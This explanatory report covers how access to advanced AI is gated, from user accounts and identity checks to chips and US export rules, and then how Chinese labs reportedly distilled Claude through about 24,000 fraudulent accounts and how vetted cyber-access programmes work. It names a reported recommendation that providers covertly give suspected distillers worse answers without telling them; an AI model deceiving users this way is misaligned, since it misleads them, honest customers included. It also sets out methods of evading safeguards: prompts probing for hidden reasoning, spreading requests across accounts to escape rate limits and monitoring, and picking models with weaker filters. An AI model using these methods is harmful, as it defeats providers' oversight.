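# How access to advanced AI is controlled, from the user account to the chip

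## What it takes to use, adapt or run an advanced model

An advanced AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most users instead send their requests over a network to a company that runs the model and returns the answers. That company depends on data centre owners, chip designers and the factories that make the chips. Each of these suppliers can refuse a customer, and governments can make them refuse. In June 2026, a US order took Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, offline.

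### From the account to the chip factory

Suppose an insurer's software sorts incoming claims with a hosted model, which customers use over a network without receiving a copy. The software sends each claim, along with a key that identifies the insurer's account, to the provider's API, the interface through which the model takes requests. Before the model responds, the provider can check whether the account is in good standing, how many requests it has already sent that day, where this request comes from and what it asks for. The provider may also have run a know-your-customer (KYC) check when the insurer signed up, to find out who the insurer is, who owns it and why it wants the service. The account is the first gate, meaning any point at which someone can grant, limit or withdraw access.

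Shevlane (2022), a researcher in AI governance, called this arrangement "structured access". The developer lets people use the model as a tool while keeping control of it, instead of publishing it as information. His example in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept in its own possession. Companies needed OpenAI's approval to build GPT-3 into a product, and the rules excluded uses such as targeted political advertising. OpenAI could monitor how customers used the model and cut off those who broke the rules. For Shevlane, much of the appeal was that such a release is reversible. People often learn how a technology affects society only when it is too late to take it back, but a developer that has kept its model can still withdraw it or restrict its use.

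An API gives users access to a model without giving them its weights, and whoever holds a copy of the weights decides whether to share them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret. Other developers publish theirs for download, which makes the model "open-weight", and then have no practical way to recall them. Leaks have undermined attempts at limited or staged release. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) recounts that Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to researchers case by case in February 2023, and that they leaked online one week after Meta began to take requests. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion first as a hosted model and later as weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

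Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. It requires accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, with enough memory between them to hold the model's weights. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated how many are needed for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At the model's original precision of two bytes per weight, the weights take up 810 gigabytes. An H100, an accelerator from the American company Nvidia, holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 11 of them. The longest prompts need extra memory, which raises the number to 12. If each weight is stored in one byte instead, 8 are enough.

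Most users do not own such machines. The accelerators that process the insurer's request are in a data centre, often one owned by a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon's subsidiary AWS, and the owner can refuse to rent them out. The cloud company bought many of them from Nvidia, which designs chips and has other companies make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines from a few suppliers, among them ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced equipment for printing circuits on silicon. Nvidia can turn down an order, TSMC can refuse to manufacture a design, and a government can forbid either company to deliver. The insurer never deals with any of these firms, but it could not use the model through its account without them.

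Access thus depends on five layers: the account, the weights, rented computers, chips and chip production.

### Using, adapting and running

The number of these layers a customer has to deal with directly depends on what it wants to do. A customer needs only an account to use a model, but needs the weights and computing power to run one. It can adapt a model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to fit a task. This can be done through an account on the provider's servers, or on any suitable computers if the customer has the weights. Shevlane similarly distinguished controls on using a model from controls on modifying and reproducing it.

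Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, which hosts published models, arranged the developer's options along a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open, which adds the training data and the rest of the system. People with a hosted chat window can only use the model, while an API may also let them fine-tune it. At the last two levels, they can run it themselves. More open access makes a model easier for outsiders to study but harder for the developer to control. Solaiman treated who gets access, everyone or only selected groups, as a separate choice. She thought limiting downloads to selected groups was unreliable because an approved researcher can send the file to someone else.

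Customers are most likely to misunderstand what they have when they fine-tune a hosted model. The insurer uploads a few thousand old claims with the correct decisions, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the insurer gets an address to which it can send new claims. AWS promised in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that its model service, Bedrock, would make a separate copy of the base model for each customer, accessible to nobody else. The customer does not receive that copy. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes such models as "managed and stored by AWS", and Anthropic tells customers that they need to host a fine-tuned Claude on Bedrock to use it. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* states that a model fine-tuned for its hosted service "can't be downloaded". The customer has exclusive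 use of the model, can encrypt it with its own key and can delete it at any time, but cannot take it away.

Full fine-tuning adjusts the weights of the base model, mostly by small amounts, so the tuned model is for practical purposes a copy of the base model. A provider that handed it over would give away the file it keeps secret. Cheaper methods leave the base weights alone and train a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. The provider could hand over an adapter at less risk, but the insurer would gain nothing, because an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on.

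The insurer can take its training data, test cases and own software with it. Microsoft invited users of OpenAI's models to bring their training data, keep their existing code and fine-tune again on Microsoft's platform. New customers had until 31 March 2026 to start on GPT-4o.

Customers who start from published weights are better off if their host lets them download the fine-tuned model. Together AI, which rents out computing power for open models, lets customers download their fine-tuned weights with a single command. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* explains how to bring such a model into Amazon's cloud if the base model's licence allows it. Microsoft's ban on downloads, however, applies to fine-tuning for its hosted service in general, with no stated exception for open-weight models.

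A provider can also end hosted fine-tuning when it has no dispute with its customers. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and to inactive ones on 2 July. Even active customers can start no new training after 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models work only as long as their base models do, and OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for 14 January 2027. If the insurer had tuned GPT-4.1, it would lose the tuned model eight days after losing the ability to train a replacement through OpenAI's service. OpenAI announced the shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

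### The cloud company as shop and as landlord

Cloud companies sell access to hosted models, both their own and other developers', and rent out accelerators on which customers can run whatever weights they have. Microsoft offers both services on one platform. In what it calls a serverless deployment, Microsoft hosts the model and the customer pays per token (a word or part of a word). Under "managed compute", the weights go onto virtual machines that are reserved for the customer and that the customer manages.

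Cloud companies that sell access to other companies' models have considerable independence from the developers. AWS keeps a separate account for each model provider in every region where it offers Bedrock, copies the provider's software into that account and gives the provider no access to it. Microsoft says that it hosts its AI platforms entirely on its own servers, with no live connection to the companies that made the models. It may share a customer's contact details and usage volume with the model's publisher, but not the prompts or the answers. A developer that wants to cut off a cloud company's customer presumably has to get the cloud company to do it. A customer turned away by one seller may still be able to buy access to the same model from another.

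The order that matters for control is the order in which a refused user would turn to alternatives: another account, published weights, rented computers, bought chips, and home-made chips. This differs from an engineer's map, which would show the cloud once, beneath the weights, because the user encounters the cloud twice, first as another place to buy an account and later, after obtaining weights, as a source of computers.

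### Exit cost

Suppose the provider closes the insurer's account. The insurer can try to get around the closure, such as by buying through a reseller or in another company's name. It can switch to a rival in the same layer, which here means fine-tuning another hosted model on the saved claims. Or it can move down a layer and run an open-weight model on rented accelerators. The same options arise when access is refused at any other layer.

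| Layer | Who can refuse | Switching means | Moving down means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The developer, or the cloud company that sells the model | An account with a rival | Running published weights |
| Weights | Whoever holds them | Another developer's weights | Training a model on rented computers |
| Rented computers | The cloud company | Another cloud company | Buying chips |
| Chips | The chip designer and its dealers | Another make of chip | Ordering chips to one's own design |
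| Chip production | The factory and its suppliers | Another factory | Building a factory, and perhaps its machines |

The exit cost of a refusal is the money, time and quality a user gives up to get comparable capability without the party that refused. The user can exit by switching or moving down, and the exit cost is the lower of the two. A user who evades the refusal still depends on the same supplier, so evasion is not an exit, but easy evasion weakens the gate as much as an easy exit does. If E, S and D are the costs of evading, switching and moving down, the exit cost is min(S, D) and the strength of the gate is min(E, S, D). Making false accounts twice as hard to open therefore does little to stop a customer who can easily get an equally good model from another provider.

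These costs differ from one user to the next. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) distinguishes between whether a developer has made a model available and whether a given person can use it in practice, which it calls accessibility. Arguments about open models tend to merge the two. Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, but running it takes at least eight H100s, which cost about $200,000 in early 2025, not including the servers. In a talk, Solaiman contrasted this with ChatGPT, whose weights are secret but which anyone who can type into a box can use. Renting the hardware narrows the gap considerably. Still, published weights offer a real way around developers' access controls to a company with engineers and a budget, but to most individuals only if somebody else hosts the model.

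*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, argues that users will get around any single point of control. It recommends simultaneous controls on computing power for training, queries to models and access through the cloud, because an adversary would find it much harder to get past all of them than past one or two. That is plausible where a user has to pass every control in turn, though the paper doesn't estimate how much harder it would be. Controls on alternative routes don't combine in this way, because a user faces only those on the route they take. Someone who downloads published weights and runs them on a machine already in the office, for example, faces neither the developer's account check nor the cloud company's.

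### The vocabulary of export controls

The US government denies access to AI technology abroad mainly through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies. The EAR cover "items", meaning physical goods, software and technology, where "technology" is the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Most items can be exported without a licence, which is BIS's authorisation for a transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used. BIS also announces how it will judge applications, such as with a "presumption of denial", which means applicants should expect a refusal, or by case-by-case review, which leaves the outcome open.

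US export rules still apply to an item after it has left the country. A dealer in Singapore who resells a controlled American chip to a buyer in another country may need a US licence for that sale too. The rules also cover some goods that were never in the United States, if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. This is how BIS can restrict what a factory in Taiwan makes for a Chinese customer.

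The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 lists those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Whether an advanced accelerator needs an export licence depends partly on where it is being shipped. Since October 2023, BIS has also required a licence when the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. Without this provision, a company in Beijing could have set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and had the chips sent there. That subsidiary now counts as Chinese for licensing purposes, but a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners does not.

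## Account rules at Anthropic and the copying of Claude's outputs

In September 2025, Anthropic began refusing access to Claude, its family of models, to companies with majority Chinese owners, wherever they operate. The US chip rules use a similar ownership test. Five months later, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI developers had used Claude anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models.

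### What the checks on an account establish

When a software company in Singapore applies for an account with an American AI provider, the provider first asks where the company is, and at this point it has only the company's word for the answer. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API, and anyone who uses the API elsewhere, or offers it to others there, risks a blocked or suspended account. Anthropic also restricts sales by region, and companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had no access even before September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

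Phone and payment checks reveal a little about an applicant but do not identify the person who will use the account. OpenAI's *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?* lists 12 countries where applicants can confirm their number through WhatsApp instead of a text message. This shows that the applicant can receive messages at that number, and a successful payment shows that a card works. The network address of a request is also weak evidence, because it gives the location of the last computer that passed the request on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its models, describes a bird flu researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through a server in the United States. Providers can learn more by combining these details, for example by linking forty accounts paid for with the same card.

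Identity documents are harder to fake. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for an original government ID from a supported country and a selfie to compare with the photo. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. For businesses, OpenAI may check the legal name, address and tax number against official records. A passport and a selfie can show that a real person applied, but not who that person works for or who will receive the model's answers.

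OpenAI's list of what a business should provide doesn't mention the business's owners, although the review may include "compliance or risk screening". Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) made ownership an explicit criterion. The rule excludes organisations whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. It also feared that foreign subsidiaries would use Claude to help their parents build competing models. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies that the rule could affect. Neither Claude nor ChatGPT was on sale in China before the rule, so the change was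 to bar Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overstated this by calling it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

If the Singapore company's shareholders appear in a public register, Anthropic can look them up. Indirect ownership is less clear. A Chinese group that owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the applicant, controls the applicant but holds only 36% of its equity. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count such a stake, though its general wording about control seems to cover it. Hidden owners are a bigger problem. Anthropic reported that MiniMax, an AI developer in Shanghai, sold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The rule also applies to companies rather than citizens, and Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality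 when a US order made nationality relevant in June 2026.

Rate limits cap how much each account can send in a given time, so an organisation with a thousand accounts can send a thousand times as much. Monitoring lets the provider see what customers ask for and look for accounts that behave alike, but it works less well when the provider has agreed not to keep a customer's prompts. One platform that served virologists in unsupported regions sent their requests to Claude through a service with such an agreement.

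Anthropic's last resort is to suspend an account, which does not stop the person behind it from opening another. In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts it associated with the virologists' platform and got partners to take down the relays the platform used. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

OpenAI and Anthropic use identity checks at different times. OpenAI asks for them before giving access to certain models and features, and applicants who fail keep the access they already had. Anthropic can demand them when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. OpenAI's check is stricter than it was in April 2025, when one ID could verify a new organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access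 to future AI models*. The check also fails honest customers. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported a failed check after software misread the language of a document, and was told that support could neither reset the check nor allow another attempt. OpenAI now says that some applicants may be able to retry or appeal, but that nobody can override a result manually.

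### How capability leaves without the weights

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret, but every customer receives its answers. In distillation, a developer uses the answers of one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. It sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student is more likely to write the same things. If the teacher answered a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, training reduces the quantity

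L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student assigns to each next token of the teacher's answer. The developer never needs the teacher's weights. It ends up with different weights, possibly in a model of another size and design, that give similar answers to similar prompts.

A developer can also use the teacher in less direct ways. It can have the teacher grade the student's attempts and then train the student to produce more of what scored well, which is a form of reinforcement learning. It can also have the teacher write thousands of tasks for the student to practise on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses of Claude.

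The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A model trained only on the answer to a hard problem learns little about how to solve the next one. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary instead of the full trace. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs kept looking for prompts that would make Claude write out its reasoning anyway. One lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude refused the vast majority, and the lab then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

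Distillation weakens Shevlane's argument that structured access is reversible. Anthropic can close an account, but it can't take back answers the customer has saved or a model trained on them.

### The February 2026 disclosure

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

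| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
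| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of tools | Request data, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

The labs reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which hold many accounts with American providers and resell access to them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. The services spread traffic across Anthropic's own API and cloud companies' platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

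Individual requests looked harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

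Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It described the kinds of evidence it held but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the three labs and campaigns for chip export controls. It used the disclosure to argue that such controls were working better than they seemed.

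In response, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that false applicants had exploited most. It also built classifiers (programs that sort requests automatically) to recognise distillation attempts, and tools to find coordinated accounts.

Coordination matters because each account's use can look ordinary on its own. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each. Anthropic didn't give the period, but over a month that would be 22 a day, no more than one busy programmer might send. Later campaigns varied widely. In one ten-day stretch, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. Operators affiliated with Alibaba sent nearly 3 million a day at their peak from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. A rate limit might catch accounts sending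 that many requests, but it would be useless against Moonshot's.

### What the data cost

The 16 million exchanges probably cost little compared with the value of what they contained. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, they came to 32 billion tokens, which would cost $480,000 at $15 per million. The length and the price are both assumptions, since Anthropic disclosed neither the length of the answers nor what the accounts paid. Prices vary widely between models. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), citing Fortune, gave $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable, which would bring the total to $1.6 million. Fable came out after the February disclosure, so the higher figure illustrates how much the estimate depends on price and is not an estimate of what the labs paid.

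The sum leaves out the cost of the prompts, which can be longer than the answers when a model has to read a lot of code. It also leaves out the resellers' fees, the cost of the engineers who wrote the prompts and filtered the answers, and the cost of the accelerators that trained the student model. These omissions make the sum too low, but others make it too high. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from three US security agencies, reports that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Proxy services also make other people pay by using stolen cards and API keys.

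The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek got by distillation. Anthropic's February figures give that claim little support. On the assumptions above, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have cost about $4,500. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI too, but the data would have to cost hundreds of times more to be significant next to $5.6 million. Their point is stronger if it refers to what the American companies spent to develop the models that produced the data.

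### How much capability transfers

Nobody has shown publicly how much the accused companies' models improved. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than those companies had collected. It also found that a model trained this way can improve in areas such as biology and hacking even when the exchanges contain little about them, because general reasoning helps with nearly everything. The safeguards that stop Claude from assisting with weapons or cyberattacks don't transfer. These findings are plausible, but Anthropic's report gives no figures for the gains.

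The agencies go further and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The White House was more cautious in an April 2026 memo, which Asia Times quoted. It said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but do allow foreign companies to release competitive products.

A proper test of how much Claude's answers help would train the same student model twice, with and without them, and compare the results. Only the accused labs could do this for their own models. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which is indirect evidence that it considered the answers useful. But a lab may value the data because it saves a few months of work, which is a much smaller benefit than gaining a capability it couldn't have developed otherwise.

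Two claims in the official account don't fully match other evidence. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so the claim can only apply to later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its open-weight model Kimi K3. In a report published two days later, Anthropic said that Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Anthropic mentioned only one distillation case involving Fable or anything more powerful, and the lab it described as trying Fable was Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai.

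### Fraud or normal practice

Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American companies have also trained on each other's outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the February accusation in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard practice.

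*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who formerly headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused of distillation, had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Anthropic later named SenseTime as a buyer of recorded conversations with Claude.

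Tian's objection concerns what the labs did with Claude's answers, but Anthropic also complains about how they got them. Using false identities and stolen cards is fraud whatever the customer does with the answers, and the owners of the stolen cards and keys are also victims. Chinese labs had no honest way to buy access, because Anthropic would have refused them. This makes a false address easier to understand, but not a stolen card. If a permitted customer trained a competing model on answers it had openly paid for, Anthropic could rely only on its terms of service, and the comparison with xAI would be much closer.

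The labs' treatment of their own users is harder to defend as standard practice. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented Claude's answers as the work of their own models. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person, believing that Moonshot's Kimi model would analyse it. Anthropic had justified its ownership rule as a way to keep Claude from serving adversaries' militaries, but this user was using Claude without knowing it.

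### Later accusations and the government's response

Other AI companies also reported attempts to copy their models in February. OpenAI told members of the House China Select Committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models by "new, obfuscated methods", Defense One (2026) reported. Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security.

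In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, it reported over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, nine times the total for all three labs in February. At 2,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, these would have cost about $4.5 million. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. The September report named seven Chinese labs.

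The US government began to act in April. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of such campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In its memo a day later, the White House blamed foreign entities based mainly in China, without naming any company, and committed the government to sharing intelligence with American developers, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

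The agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing helps because a lab can divide its requests between sellers so that none of them sees the whole pattern. Labs also move to whichever model is easiest to copy, so stronger protection at one developer may send distillers to a competitor. Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled its results, and turned to an older Claude model and the leading model of another American lab. Its employees chose those models expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker.

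The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), providers can limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the style or switch the customer to a less capable model without notice. A banned customer knows it must find a new account, but one that doesn't notice its answers have become worse may train on them. However, the warning signs include round-the-clock use, and the insurer's claims software from the previous section runs day and night and sends thousands of nearly identical prompts. If the provider mistook the insurer for a distiller, the insurer would get worse decisions on its claims and no explanation.

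## Vetted access to models with strong hacking skills: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Two customers with accounts in good standing may get different answers from the same model. Since April 2026, Anthropic has reserved the hacking abilities of its strongest models for organisations it has vetted. OpenAI, which had begun vetting security professionals in February, does much the same with GPT-6 Astra. Security teams want these abilities so they can find and fix flaws in their software, but attackers can use the same findings to break in.

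### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

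Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling it. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, got access for defensive work, as did over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

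Most of this evidence comes from the company that makes the model, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested it independently on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts in May. AISI found that this version outperformed both earlier ones and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

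An unresolved failure at any of the 32 steps ends the attack. If each step succeeded independently with probability p, completing the range 60% of the time would require p³² = 0.6, which makes p about 98.4%. A model can retry a failed step, so it can be less reliable than that on each try, but it has to recover from nearly all its mistakes. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Results from a simulated network also don't establish how often the model would succeed against a real company.

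### One model with two sets of filters

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for selected partners, but with stricter classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic could release Fable 5 because it had largely given up on precision, so the model blocks security work that could help either attackers or defenders, whoever asks for it.

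Suppose the insurer's security team suspects a flaw in the company's claims website and asks Fable 5 for an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in, to prove the danger is real. A classifier checks the request. If the request looks too risky, it goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The user gets a message that the weaker model is responding, according to *Behold Mythos!*. US agencies recommended an approach in which suspected distillers would get no such message. Anthropic has to choose how suspicious a request must look before rerouting it. A lower threshold stops more attackers but sends more honest users to the weaker model.

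The arrangement has continued in later versions. By November, Fable 5.2 was sending flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Businesses that use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the two products are still the same model and attributes differences in their scores to Fable's safeguards. On a test of scientific research, where the safeguards rarely matter, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Both start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so vetted customers pay no extra for the hacking abilities.

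Because Fable and Mythos have the same weights, Anthropic can grant or revoke a customer's access to Mythos without training or delivering another model. The drawback is that anyone who fully defeated Fable's filters would have Mythos.

In June, Anthropic added the condition that it would keep business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, even if the customers used the models through another company's platform. It said it would use the records to deal with misuse and not to train models. A filter that judges requests one at a time can miss an attack divided into harmless-looking parts, just as it can miss distillation spread over many accounts. Stored records let Anthropic compare requests and have a person review those that the software flags.

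Some customers objected. The research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that safety monitoring now sat close to "potential government visibility". A bank or law firm may also have promised its clients that no outsider would keep their data. Anthropic responded in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports. This system keeps the records on infrastructure the customer controls, where Anthropic's monitoring software checks them. It was still not generally available in early December, but in the meantime eligible customers could use Fable 5.2 with no retention.

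### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began with a wider group. According to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

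The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that OpenAI runs around a general model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model can still refuse certain requests because OpenAI trained it to. Daybreak Red gives access to models with additional training, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol made to be better at some hacking tasks and to refuse less.

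OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share that each model carried out:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
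| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests. Sol's training held it back, so OpenAI had to change the weights to get a model that would do the work. Blue is more useful for less sensitive jobs, such as analysing malware, which this test didn't cover. The Red model isn't better at everything. In another OpenAI test, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports.

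GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" on its scale for cybersecurity risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Daybreak organisations got it first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API developers within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity features for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

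OpenAI reduces Astra's refusals for a user with Blue approval only if the user's organisation also has Red approval. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, Red must also be switched on for the request. A defender with only Blue approval, even if it worked well with GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore faces the same safeguards as the public on the newer models.

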